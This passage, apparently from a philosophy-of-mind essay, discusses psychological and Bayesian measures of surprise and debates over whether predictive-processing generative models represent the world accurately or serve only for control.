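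Experimenters get round this by creating the expectation themselves. They show participants a run of similar stimuli and then change something, such as the colour of a shape or the sex of a speaker's voice. In one version, the last picture in a face-rating task was the participant's own face, which the experimenters had photographed secretly. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reports that such changes reliably surprise most participants, but not if the same change has already happened in earlier trials. In a quiz study, people's surprise at the answers had an average correlation of 0.78 with how unexpected the answers were. These findings tie surprise to unexpectedness, but most cannot separate contradiction from improbability, because a change after many repetitions contradicts the participant's expectation and is also improbable.

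The theory also allows that when the toaster pops up with a bang, its owner may be startled rather than surprised. Startle is a defensive reflex to abrupt, intense stimulation, such as a pistol shot. It begins within about 40 milliseconds and closes the eyes. Surprise takes at least 200 to 300 milliseconds and widens the eyes, when it shows in the face at all. A loud bang can startle someone who was warned, and a soft sound can surprise someone without startling them. If the toaster's owner jumps only from startle, the toaster is no longer a counterexample to Bayesian surprise.

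Reisenzein and colleagues also separate surprise from the orienting response, in which a person turns their senses and attention towards something new or important. People orient to their own name even when they expect to hear it.

### Expectations under scrutiny

The cognitive scientists Emiliano Lorini and Cristiano Castelfranchi formalized a similar distinction in logic. In their account, an expectation is "under scrutiny" when the agent attends to it and checks it against what the agent perceives. Other expectations are in the background, where the agent can retrieve them, and some are only implicit, so the agent would have to infer them.

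Mismatch-based surprise occurs when the agent perceives something that it believes to be incompatible with an expectation it is checking. Its intensity is the probability the agent gave to that expectation. A traveller who runs to the station, confident of finding the eight o'clock train there, feels this surprise on seeing an empty platform. Astonishment occurs when the agent recognises that what it perceives is implausible in itself, and its intensity is the probability the agent gave to the event not happening. An office worker expecting a friend at six o'clock is astonished when a policeman knocks at 5.53, but there is no mismatch because the friend may still come at six.

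Mismatch-based surprise and astonishment can occur together. Suppose Mary gave a probability of 0.6 to Bob being at the door, 0.3 to a student and 0.1 to Bill. When Bill comes in, her mismatch-based surprise is 0.6 and her astonishment is 0.9. Astonishment is always at least as strong as mismatch-based surprise, because the scrutinised expectation and the event that contradicts it cannot both come true.

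Lorini and Castelfranchi's formula for astonishment is one minus the probability of the event. This is the state prediction error of the previous section, so it has the same problem with the green BMW. It implies that a driver who sees one and stops to recall how rare such cars are must be astonished. Their informal description of astonishment, as difficulty in making sense of what one perceives, fits the driver better because a parked BMW is easy to make sense of. Only their mismatch-based surprise requires that an event contradict an expectation the agent is holding.

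### Does surprise require the concept of belief?

In *Rational Animals*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an agent is surprised only if it recognises that its belief has been contradicted. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, Davidson argued, the man must be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He must therefore believe that his earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be true or false. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have this concept, and that anything with beliefs must be capable of surprise. He concluded that animals without language have no beliefs.

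Animals and infants seem to be counterexamples. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh described letting a monkey watch him hide banana under a cup, then secretly replacing it with lettuce. Monkeys will normally eat lettuce, but this one left it alone and searched around the cup. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found in the 1980s that five-month-old infants look longer when a screen appears to swing through a solid box than when the box stops it. But children do not usually pass the standard spoken tests of understanding false beliefs until about age four.

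A defender of Davidson could reply that these creatures react to a discrepancy without being surprised. This is somewhat plausible for the infants, who may look longer at an event simply because it is new to them. It is less plausible for the monkey, which kept looking for something that was missing. The monkey's reaction was not startle either, since a piece of lettuce is neither loud nor sudden.

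Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails on every reading of "concept of belief", including "the ability to attribute mental states". Its premises are all true only if the term changes meaning partway through, in which case the conclusion does not follow. If the concept is demanding enough to require language, it is doubtful that surprise requires it, but if it is simple enough for every surprised creature to have, it may not require language.

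The schema theory shows how a creature could be surprised without having the concept of belief. Its mechanism compares beliefs with new information and produces a signal that varies in strength but has no propositional content. A creature with this mechanism needs beliefs that evidence can contradict, but not beliefs about those beliefs. An adult may then think "I was wrong", but on this theory that thought is part of the analysis that follows surprise. Davidson's argument therefore fits a reflective kind of surprise better than surprise in general.

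### A measure that includes commitment

In *Balancing New Against Old Information*, Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner define an agent's commitment to its belief as the negative of the belief's entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the agent is certain of one hypothesis and highest if the agent gives every hypothesis the same probability.

Their measure, confidence-corrected surprise, compares the agent's current belief with the conclusion of a "naive observer", who starts with no preference among the hypotheses and sees only the latest observation. By Bayes' theorem, the naive observer's belief in hypothesis h is

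N(h|o) = P(o|h) / Σ P(o|h)

and the agent's surprise is the KL divergence between the two beliefs:

S = KL(P(h) ‖ N(h|o))

Written out, this contains the observation's expected surprisal, averaged over the agent's hypotheses. The identity in the previous section splits that average into surprisal and Bayesian surprise with the prior first. The whole measure is then

S = surprisal + Bayesian surprise + commitment + log Σ P(o|h)

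The last term depends on the observation and the set of hypotheses, but not on how much the agent believes each one.

In the paper's main example, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. Each of four hypotheses makes a different candidate almost certain to win and divides the small remaining probability, ε, equally among the other three. A well-informed colleague gives a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis favouring candidate 1 and 0.25 to the one favouring candidate 2. An uninterested colleague gives 0.25 to each hypothesis. The table shows the result if candidate 2 wins, with ε set at 0.03 for illustration. The last term of the formula is zero in this case.

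| | Informed colleague | Uninterested colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to candidate 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surprisal | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Bayesian surprise | 2.99 bits | 2.99 bits |
| Commitment | −0.81 bits | −2.00 bits |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 4.18 bits | 2.99 bits |

The informed colleague is more surprised, as the conflict view predicts. Bayesian surprise is the same for both colleagues, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used, so the difference comes entirely from commitment. The paper incorrectly suggests that Bayesian surprise would also be greater for the informed colleague once both had updated their beliefs.

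Unlike Bayesian surprise, the measure can be computed before the agent revises its belief, so it could control how much the agent learns from an event. It also fits the puzzlement in a joke. Two goldfish are in a tank, and one tells the other to man the guns while it drives. The word "goldfish" commits the listener to a glass tank, but the guns make sense only in a military one. A listener who had kept both meanings in mind would have been less puzzled.

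However, the measure does not fall to zero when there is no expectation to contradict. The uninterested colleague's surprise is 2.99 bits, well above the 0.88 bits that the informed colleague would get if candidate 1 won. The uninterested colleague's surprise also depends on ε, and rises to 5.5 bits if ε is 0.003 instead of 0.03, although this person still has no opinion about who will win.

A deeper problem is that an agent can be committed to a hypothesis without being committed to any prediction. In the coin-tossing example from the previous section, agent A is certain that the coin is fair, and agent B is evenly split between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heads. If those are the only three hypotheses, confidence-corrected surprise is 1.58 bits for A and 1.32 bits for B, whichever way the coin lands. A gets the higher value because it is more committed to its hypothesis, even though that hypothesis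 makes heads and tails equally likely. The chief executive example hides this problem because each of its hypotheses makes one winner almost certain.

### When the favourite wins

Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, looked for a formula that would give artificial agents human-like levels of surprise. They gave ten people 20 short scenarios about elections and sports contests with two to four possible winners. In some scenarios, participants first estimated the probability of each result, then learned the actual result and rated their surprise. In the others, they learned the result first. The researchers fed each person's probabilities into eight formulas and compared the output with that person's surprise ratings.

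The participants reported no surprise when the most expected result occurred, even if it was far from certain. This was also true of ties. If two candidates each had a probability of 0.40 and a third had 0.20, a win for either of the leading pair surprised nobody. Surprisal cannot reproduce this, since it is above zero for every result that was not certain. The formula that fitted best used the gap between the favourite's probability and the winner's:

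surprise = log₂(1 + P(favourite) − P(winner))

| Winner's probability | Surprisal | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the favourite) | 0.86 bits | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.32 bits | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.58 |

Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for one minus the winner's probability. Macedo and colleagues left surprisal out of this comparison because its values cover a different range from the ratings. They could still have reported its correlation with the ratings, which does not depend on scale, though the different range is a good reason not to compare the sizes of the errors.

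The study found no surprise at a favourite's win, as the conflict view predicts, but it is weak evidence. Ten people rated how surprised they would be by imaginary results, and the researchers arrived at the best-fitting formula after seeing the same ratings they tested it on. Reisenzein and colleagues, however, report that in other studies one minus the probability of an outcome fits people's surprise at quiz answers and two-outcome lotteries very well. That formula predicts some surprise even when the favourite wins. They suggest that people take the favourite into account when they have more than two possible results in mind.

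The gap formula is closely related to Bayesian surprise. When the favourite loses, learning the result raises the winner's probability to 1 and lowers the favourite's to 0. Adding the sizes of these two changes and taking the logarithm gives the gap formula. It therefore also measures belief change, but it covers only two outcomes and uses a simpler distance than KL divergence.

### Surprisal and felt surprise

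The participants in these studies could report their own expectations, but predictive processing applies surprisal and prediction error to sensory signals and internal models that people know nothing about. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, leading advocates of predictive processing, say that these quantities are not surprise in the ordinary sense. For them, surprisal describes how improbable a sensory signal is under the brain's model, while surprise in the ordinary sense is something a person feels.

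One reason to distinguish prediction error from felt surprise is that prediction error never stops. If they were the same, everyone would be surprised all the time. Hohwy makes this point in a comment on Kiefer's *Surprise and Misrepresentation*, which discusses a chapter of Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*. Kiefer adds that an error signal need not mean that the brain predicted wrongly. It may only reflect something perception has not yet settled, such as which of several objects a shape belongs to. In that case the signal contradicts no expectation, much like the BMW in the car park.

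Suppose a magician pulls back a curtain to reveal an elephant. The audience's brains quickly settle on "elephant", because that explains the light reaching their eyes better than anything else. Little prediction error then remains, but the audience is still amazed, so felt surprise must differ from the error that remains once the brain has recognized the elephant. Felt surprise could still be the same as surprisal in this example, because an elephant on stage was presumably improbable under the brain's model, and recognizing it does not change that.

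The more informative cases are those in which a person expects one thing but their sensory or motor system is set for another. If an experimenter announces that an odd tone is about to interrupt a regular series, the tone can still trigger an orienting response, but according to Reisenzein and colleagues it causes no surprise. Raymond Reynolds and Adolfo Bronstein found something similar in walking. After people had stepped several times onto a moving platform, the experimenters told them that it would now stay still. The participants still swayed forward when they stepped on, as people do on a broken escalator, because their control of balance was set for movement even though they knew the platform would not move.

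People can also be surprised when nothing changes. Reisenzein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Niepel in which participants were surprised when a change that the experimenter had announced did not take place. They saw the same kind of stimulus as on the earlier trials, which a system that tracked recent stimuli would have predicted.

Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel define surprise as the signal that the mechanism they propose produces when it detects a mismatch, and suggest that the feeling of surprise may simply be a person's awareness of this signal. On their definition, a quantity computed unconsciously can be surprise in the ordinary sense, as long as it comes from comparing the person's own beliefs with new information and has the usual effects on attention and thought. An error in the early processing of sound would not qualify just because a researcher calls it surprise. Researchers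 use the word for different quantities in different studies, and Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues say in *Surprise and novelty in the brain* that this makes it uncertain whether the studies concern the same mechanisms.

Researchers could resolve some of the disagreement by saying whose model they are using. A tone announced in advance has high surprisal under a model that tracks recent tones, but low surprisal under the listener's own beliefs. Even when surprisal is calculated from a person's own beliefs, it differs from felt surprise. Someone who is unsure that a favourite will win may not feel surprised when it does, even though the win has some surprisal.

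## The view that the agent's model should mirror the causes of its observations

Many philosophers who write about predictive processing think an agent's generative model represents the world by copying, at least in part, the structure of the causes that act on its senses. Jakob Hohwy, Alex Kiefer and Paweł Gładziejewski have all developed versions of this view. On this view, the agent misrepresents its surroundings where the copy is wrong, so the model's truth matters even though a researcher can calculate the agent's surprise without knowing whether the model is true.

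Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is how it presents the world as being, from its vehicle, which is the physical thing that carries the content. The sentence "The street is wet" has the same content whether it is written in ink or chalk, but the vehicle is different. Only something with content can be mistaken, so a weather forecast can be wrong about the sun but a stone warmed by the sun cannot.

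### The model as a map

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey complained that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" for almost anything that comes between a stimulus and a response. Frogs, for example, have cells that respond to passing insects and cause the tongue to snap. Researchers call these cells bug detectors, but in Ramsey's view they are only a link in a causal chain. He challenged anyone who calls something a representation to show that it does a representation's job.

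Gładziejewski answered the challenge by comparing the generative model with a map. A map shares its structure with the terrain, so a station shown between the bridge and the market is between them in the city too. People use the map to decide where to walk. They can also use it away from the place it shows, for instance to study the streets of Tokyo from Europe. And they can discover that it is wrong by ending up in the wrong place, without seeing the city from above. Gładziejewski relies on all four properties because one alone proves little, just as a key has to match its lock but isn't thought to represent it.

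Something that represents in this way is a structural representation. At least some of its parts must correspond one to one with parts of its target, and the relations among those parts must correspond as well. It does not have to look like its target.

A generative model has no north or south, so its resemblance to the world must be of another kind. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain Gładziejewski's account with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat's model should resemble the world in three respects:

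- **Likelihoods.** The sights and sensations that the model makes probable, given a lever, should be the ones that levers really produce.
- **Dynamics.** The variables for lever and food should affect each other as pressing the lever affects the arrival of food.
- **Priors.** If the rat meets working levers more often than dummies, the model should make working levers more probable before any evidence comes in.

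An agent should act more successfully the more closely its model resembles the causes of its observations. Gładziejewski imagines someone who mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it. The person's model may fail to distinguish tigers from toys, like a map with a street missing. Or the model may be good but the light poor, in which case the person is like a walker who has an accurate map but is wrong about their location on it. In both cases, the brain can detect the mistake only through a large prediction error, which does not reveal which kind of mistake it has made.

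Active inference complicates the demand for accuracy because it uses predictions that are false when the agent makes them. The rat presses the lever by predicting the sensations of a pressed lever while the lever is still up, then moving until the prediction comes true. Pain and Mann treat this as systematic misrepresentation. Gładziejewski compares such a prediction to a cross that marks a traveller's destination rather than their present position. His comparison seems better, since marking a destination makes no false claim about where the traveller is now. It limits the demand for accuracy to the parts of the model that describe how things are.

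### Kiefer and Hohwy's measures of misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy wanted to measure how badly an agent misrepresents the world. They write h for a hypothesis about hidden causes and e for the sensory evidence, which correspond to s and o in the earlier notation.

Kiefer and Hohwy begin with a measure that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983 for an early neural network, the KL divergence between the sensory input that the network's model would generate and the input that the environment produces. They object that this compares only the input. Different arrangements of causes could produce the same input, so a network could score perfectly while having the causes wrong. They think this would almost never happen in practice, but because it is possible, the measure is only a proxy for misrepresentation.

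They therefore compare beliefs about causes instead:

KL(q(h) ‖ p(h|e))

Here q(h) is the recognition density, the agent's current guess, and p(h|e) is the exact posterior under its own generative model. Suppose someone hears barking and concludes that the neighbour's dog is out for a walk, but their own model, applied correctly, makes it more likely that the dog is in its pen. The divergence between q(h) and p(h|e) is then above zero, and Kiefer and Hohwy count the guess as a misrepresentation.

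Free energy is surprisal plus this divergence. An agent can reduce the divergence by improving its guess, without being told where the dog really is. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore call it accessible from the animal's perspective, although strictly the agent can compute only the total free energy.

They acknowledge that a value of zero shows only that the guess agrees with the agent's model. The model itself may be wrong. To measure that, they introduce c(h), the actual distribution of causes in the environment, and propose a second divergence:

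KL(p(h|e) ‖ c(h))

For a fair comparison, c(h) has to give the actual probabilities of the causes when the evidence e is present. An outside observer could in principle work out these probabilities, but the agent cannot.

An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Each night, a street gets rain, a cleaning truck or neither, independently of other nights. Rain and the truck both wet the pavement. A resident knows about both but mistakes each one's frequency for the other's.

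| | Resident's model | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 night in 40 | 19 nights in 40 |
| Truck | 19 nights in 40 | 1 night in 40 |
| Neither | 20 nights in 40 | 20 nights in 40 |
| Wet pavement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rain, given wet pavement | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Truck, given wet pavement | 0.95 | 0.05 |

On a wet morning, the resident applies Bayes' theorem correctly, so q(h) equals p(h|e) and the internal measure is zero. The objective measure is

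0.05 log₂(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.05) = 3.8 bits

Hinton and Sejnowski's measure is also zero, because the model predicts the right proportion of wet mornings. Wet pavement has a surprisal of 1 bit both for this resident and for a neighbour who knows the true frequencies. The resident will never discover that the model is wrong by watching the pavement, however long they watch.

The internal measure can also be high when a belief is right. Suppose a second resident has the same wrong model but miscalculates, and concludes from the wet pavement that rain is 95% likely. That belief matches the facts, but its internal measure is 3.8 bits. The measure shows how far an agent's belief departs from its own model, which is a failure of inference but not always an error about the world.

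Kiefer and Hohwy could reply that real agents observe more than a pavement. If the resident can also see a roof, which gets wet from rain but not from the truck, the model predicts a wet roof on one morning in 40, when the true figure is 19 in 40. Hinton and Sejnowski's measure rises from zero to 1.9 bits per morning, and the resident has a reason to revise the model. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to track the objective one over time because the world supervises learning in this way, though whether learning closes the objective gap is a separate question.

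On the objective measure, a faint suspicion of an imaginary cause is infinitely worse than complete ignorance of a real one. Suppose a resident gives a tiny probability to a leaking water main that does not exist. The leak's actual probability is zero, so the divergence is infinite. A resident who has never heard of the truck and attributes every wet morning to rain has a divergence of only 0.07 bits. Kiefer and Hohwy call the measure "promising", but it would need some adjustment before anyone could use it to rank models.

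Kiefer and Hohwy intend ignorance to count as error. Suppose an agent has a single category, "dog-or-sheep". Everything it puts there is a dog or a sheep, so the agent seems ignorant rather than mistaken. But dogs and sheep have differently shaped faces, so the true distribution of face shapes in the category has two peaks. On their account, an agent that treats the category as one kind of thing assumes a simpler world than the real one, so it will fit a single bell curve to the face shapes and predict faces badly.

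### Does a divergence measure content?

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, deny that a KL divergence can measure misrepresentation. They argue that it is a measure of information and is equivalent to covariance, the tendency of two things to vary together. Covariance does not entail representational content. A stone's temperature, for example, varies with the sunshine, but the stone does not represent the sun. They conclude that a brain could reduce the divergence without representing anything, and offer an enactive account of Bayesian updating without representations.

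The step to covariance is doubtful as a general claim. Mutual information is one kind of KL divergence, and for normally distributed variables it depends only on their correlation, but other variables can depend on each other and still have zero covariance. Kiefer and Hohwy's measure also compares two distributions over the same hypotheses, not two variables. But the objection doesn't need this step, because we can calculate the KL divergence between the colour distributions of sweets in two jars even though neither jar misrepresents the other.

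The wet street also shows that the objective measure presupposes content, because an observer can say that the resident is wrong by 3.8 bits only by already knowing which hypothesis is about rain and which is about the truck. Suppose the resident's model represented these only as two unlabelled causes of wet pavement, one common and one rare. If the observer matched the common cause with rain, the model would fit the street perfectly. A theory on which resemblance alone fixes content would have to allow this match, and the resident would no longer be mistaken.

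Kiefer and Hohwy have an answer, because they do not derive content from the divergence. They hold that a hypothesis gets its content from its place in the whole network, including inferences such as the one from "it's raining" to "the street is wet". A real resident also believes that rain wets roofs and that trucks are noisy, and these connections determine which hypothesis is which. Having a good model normally produces covariance with the world, but that covariance is not the source of the model's content. In an earlier summary of Hohwy's work, Kiefer named misrepresentation and the choice between causal and descriptive theories of content as the most important topics for working out which account of content fits the theory. This answer favours descriptive theories, on which a state is about whatever fits its role in the model, rather than whatever regularly causes it.

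Kirchhoff and Robertson are right that the KL divergence is not enough for content, but that does not show that predictive brains lack content. Wanja Wiese's *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* separates the mathematical contents of the brain's states from their cognitive contents and treats the relation between the two as the main problem. The KL divergence belongs to the mathematical contents.

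Pain and Mann propose that the signals passed between levels of the brain's model get content from their function as well as from structural resemblance. They take this theory, called teleosemantics, from Ruth Millikan. On this theory, a signal is about whatever must be the case in the world for the receiver's response to do what selection or learning has shaped it to do. The stone's temperature has no such function, so it has no content. Pain and Mann write for readers who already accept that the brain has representations.

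They treat reducing prediction error, increasing mutual information with the world, and representing the world accurately as the same thing, which is open to question. The first resident's beliefs carry as much information about the night's events as the pavement can provide, but are still wrong about what usually makes it wet.

### Priors as biases

Nicoletta Orlandi accepts that Bayesian theories may correctly describe how the visual system becomes attuned to its environment, but she objects to treating the model's priors and likelihoods as maps, pictures or sentences. She argues that they are biases, features of the system that incline it towards some outcomes over others. Asking whether such a bias is accurate makes no more sense than asking whether a door that tends to swing shut is accurate.

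Orlandi also thinks that priors explain little. The statistical regularities of natural scenes, which researchers have measured, may be enough to explain what people see in good viewing conditions. If a single contour nearly always causes a certain pattern on the retina, people who receive that pattern see a single contour.

Kiefer and Hohwy agree that an individual prior is not a map, but they attribute the resemblance to the whole network of hypotheses. They also argue that Orlandi leaves out half of the explanation, because the fact that contours usually cause the pattern does not explain how the brain comes to respond as if it had that information. Orlandi could say that evolution and learning have wired the brain to respond this way, but Kiefer and Hohwy think that the hard part is explaining how the wiring does it, and that such explanations use representations.

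Kiefer and Hohwy draw their evidence from machine learning. Engineers have trained neural networks on images without labels, and the networks developed units that respond to edges and, at higher levels, to whole objects. Many of these networks also learn to generate images like those in their training data. Kiefer and Hohwy say it would be difficult even to describe this achievement without talking about representations. This shows that the word "representation" is useful to engineers, but they often apply it to any internal state that carries information about another layer, and Orlandi requires much more than that.

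Gładziejewski's point about using a map away from the place it shows is a better test. A model can still run when there is no input, but a bias in how a system handles input then has no obvious role. Brain areas for perception and action are active when people imagine things, and some researchers have proposed that the brain uses its generative model to simulate scenes in dreams. Gładziejewski regards these findings as preliminary.

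### Finding the map in the brain

Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, argues that nobody has shown which physical thing in the brain resembles the world. Gładziejewski had argued that a generative model can be treated as a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each variable and arrows for the dependencies between them, and that such graphs share the structure of what they depict. Facchin accepts this about graphs. But a graph is a mathematical object, and the vehicle of a representation has to be a concrete thing that can affect what the brain does next, so the graph's resemblance to the world does not establish that neurons resemble it.

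Facchin then considers several candidates for the vehicle, including the strengths of the connections between neurons, since artificial networks store much of what they learn in their connection weights. But each weight contributes to many memories and each memory depends on many weights, so the weights do not correspond one to one with parts of the world. Relaxing that requirement would leave the vehicle without definite content. For example, if one part of a map stood for both the station and the market, the map would be accurate whenever either was next to the bridge.

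Another candidate is the whole brain. Karl Friston has pointed out that the visual cortex has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is, which reflects how these vary independently in the world. Facchin grants that this is a structural resemblance, but objects that a whole brain is always in causal contact with the world, so nobody could use it as a map while out of contact with the world.

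That objection assumes that detachment requires an absence of causal contact, a strict definition that Facchin takes from an earlier paper by Gładziejewski. In his later comparison with maps, Gładziejewski also allows partial detachment, as when a driver follows satellite navigation through a city. The driver is in the city but relies on the device to anticipate turns that are not yet in view. A whole-brain model could meet this weaker condition.

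Facchin also argues that Kiefer and Hohwy's version makes resemblance redundant. If a hypothesis gets its content from its role in the network, it has that content whether or not the network resembles anything. Kiefer and Hohwy can accept much of this. They want their theory to allow people to represent imaginary worlds and to be radically wrong about the real one, so they hold that a model represents a possible world. Resemblance to the actual world then makes the model accurate but does not give it content. This position is coherent, though it gives resemblance a smaller role than Gładziejewski's account of maps does.

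It remains unclear which physical structure, or vehicle, is supposed to be the model. Facchin finds that researchers have applied the word "model" to the whole brain, to the connections between neurons, to single levels of the cortex and even to part of the spinal cord. He adds that the brain might encode a model without being one, just as his hard drive contains drafts of his essay but is not a draft. An ordinary computer can run a generative model using arbitrary symbols that do not resemble what they represent. Facchin concludes that the structural view currently lacks justification, not that it is false.

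His criticism mostly does not affect the objective measure of misrepresentation. The measure compares probabilities, so it can apply to an agent whose brain does not physically resemble the world, as long as something else gives the agent's hypotheses their content. *Moderate Predictive Processing* likewise treats the dispute as being about the contents of generative models rather than the functional roles of the brain's structures. It recommends caution because predictive processing itself constrains those contents too little.

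### Recent exchanges about realism

Kirchhoff has since broadened his criticism. In his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that talk of neural representation and computation rests on idealised models, which makes it hard to be a realist about either. Frances Egan, a philosopher with her own account of computational models, denies his charge that she confuses the map with the territory, but he defends it in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*.

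Tobias Schlicht has challenged the representational view on a different point. He argues that predictive processing leads to Kant's transcendental idealism, the view that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. If so, its supporters could not claim to give a complete, realist and naturalistic account of the mind. In *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025), Hohwy accepts that perception gives only indirect access to the world but rejects Schlicht's conclusion. He draws on the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz to defend structural realism, broadly the view that people can know how things in the world are related even if they cannot know what those things are in themselves. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (2025), Gładziejewski applies structural realism to ordinary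 objects and the self, starting from Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns.

Structural realism suits a theory that compares the brain's model to a map, because a map records relations and leaves out most of what a place is like. But it does not guarantee that an agent has the relations right. Hohwy's answer to Schlicht relies on "self-evidencing", which means actively seeking sensory evidence for one's own model of oneself and the world. He develops the idea at length in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026). The resident who looks only at the pavement can seek such evidence every morning and still believe that nearly all the water comes from the truck.

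## The view that the agent's model is for control and need not be accurate

Supporters of an action-oriented view think a generative model exists to keep an organism alive and help it act. It can therefore leave out most of the world, and its errors matter only if they lead to worse actions. If the resident only wants to avoid slipping on the way to work, it makes no difference whether rain or a truck wet the pavement, because the resident's false model leads to the same careful steps as a true one. Supporters think this is the normal case. Many of them are enactivists, who think of cognition as an organism's skilled dealings with its surroundings rather than the building of an inner picture.

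### The crooked scientist

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, use the free-energy formula to argue for this view. They argue against Hohwy's claim, which goes back to Helmholtz, that the brain works like a scientist testing hypotheses about the hidden causes of its sensations. A better guess about those causes lowers free energy but does not change surprisal. To reduce surprisal, they argue, the organism has to act.

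Surprisal here is measured against a "bodily distribution", which describes the conditions in which the organism can stay alive. For a human, a body temperature of 37 °C has low surprisal and one of 10 °C has very high surprisal. The organism doesn't know this distribution and has only its own expectations to go by. Someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C could come to expect 39.8 °C, and would then predict the thermometer perfectly. They would not survive for long, because changing the expectation doesn't change what the body needs. A doctor might help by bringing the temperature down.

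In another of their examples, a person falling down the stairs might predict the fall correctly. The person's brain still has to treat falling as improbable and standing as probable, so that the person does everything they can to regain their balance. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, because it is committed in advance to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the experiment until the result confirms it.

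They also borrow a case from Hohwy, in which someone is sinking to the bottom of the sea with a weight around their feet. The person may perceive their situation accurately and still drown. They need to notice the penknife in their pocket. Psychologists call such opportunities for action affordances. Which ones stand out depends on the organism's needs and situation. For example, a hungry person feels drawn to an apple, and someone feels compelled to answer a ringing phone when alone but not in the middle of a conversation.

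The drowning example shows that accurate perception is not enough, but the person still has to be right about which pocket holds the knife. The fever example also depends on accuracy, because an internal mechanism that regulates temperature to 38 °C when the body needs 37 °C misrepresents what the body needs. So this version of the enactive view still requires the model to be accurate, but much of what it has to represent accurately concerns the organism.

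### What a model can leave out

*Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of model. An explicit model has variables for things outside the agent, such as objects and places. An action-oriented model explains sensations as the results of the agent's own movements.

A rodent could use either kind to judge how far away an object is. In one simulation, the model covers only how far the whiskers swing and the touch expected at the end of each swing. The next swing is wider if the expected touch doesn't come, and narrower if a touch comes unexpectedly. After a few cycles, the whiskers swing just far enough to reach the object. An observer can then read the distance from the size of the swing, although the model has no variable for distance or for the object.

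Pezzulo and colleagues give other examples. A baseball outfielder can catch a ball without predicting its path, by running so that it appears to move at a constant speed. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, much of the brain's activity follows repeating sequences of crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm might get around without a model of its surroundings, by adjusting these sequences in response to what it touches.

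An agent's task can also determine which details its model keeps. Pezzulo and colleagues trained neural networks to compress 500,000 small pictures, each showing one corridor in the upper half and one in the lower half. A network that only had to reproduce the pictures spread its internal codes evenly according to the corridors' positions. Another network had little capacity and also had to classify the corridors as aligned or not. Its codes formed two groups, which suited the classification task but preserved the positions less precisely.

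A model may also contain structure that the world lacks. Ramstead and colleagues point out that nothing in the world corresponds to a complex hand movement until somebody makes it. The model has to specify the movement first, and the world acquires that structure when the agent acts. They suggest that an organism's model is therefore usually more deeply structured than the process the organism is dealing with, except when it is dealing with another person.

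The examples of the whiskers, the outfielder and the worm all involve responding to something present. Planning a route or imagining a meal involves something absent, and Pezzulo and colleagues think such tasks require a model that can run without input. They therefore place explicit and action-oriented models on a spectrum and say one animal can have both. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that planning may reuse skills developed for acting, or rely on aids that people arrange around themselves, but they leave open whether planning ever requires inner representations.

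### Does the organism contain its model?

Ramstead and colleagues make a more radical claim: an organism's bodily states encode only the recognition density, while its behaviour "entails" the generative model.

Some physical state must carry the values of the recognition density, such as a mean and a precision, and change when the organism's guess changes. The generative model, P(o,s), relates causes to observations. It defines free energy, and so determines which changes in the guess or in behaviour would reduce free energy, but on this account no physical state stores the model. An organism entails the model by updating its guesses and acting in ways that reduce the free energy it defines. In a roughly similar way, a cyclist's speed, lean and steering stay in a relation that a physicist could write as an equation, though the equation is not written anywhere in the cyclist.

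Ramstead and colleagues argue that the generative model is a control system, and that philosophers who treat it as an inner map are mistaken. They accept that something in the organism may resemble the world in a way that guides action, but they say it is whatever encodes the recognition density. In their view, the generative model uses this resemblance.

Pezzulo and colleagues say instead that connections between neurons could encode the model's structure and parameters, while neuronal activity encodes current beliefs. Karl Friston is an author of both papers. The two positions are closer than they look, because an agent that learns has a recognition density over its model's parameters as well as over hidden states. The learned parameter values are therefore part of the recognition density, which the brain can encode on either account. That leaves only the model's form for behaviour to entail,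 meaning which variables it has and how they depend on each other. But it is hard to see how the form could affect behaviour unless something in the organism, such as its wiring, were responsible for it.

Bruineberg and colleagues argue for a similar position using the example of pendulum clocks. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step, because each one moves the beam slightly. Once they have synchronised, the motion of either clock predicts the motion of the other, so in a thin sense each is a model of the other, though neither needs to be described as inferring what the other is doing. The example shows that being a model may require very little. But clocks have no needs that keeping in step could serve, so the example cannot explain how a model keeps an organism alive.

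### The good regulator theorem

Ramstead and colleagues and Pezzulo and colleagues both appeal to a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In Ramstead and colleagues' version, one system can control another if and only if it is a statistical model of that system's relevant properties, but Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result.

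In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome:

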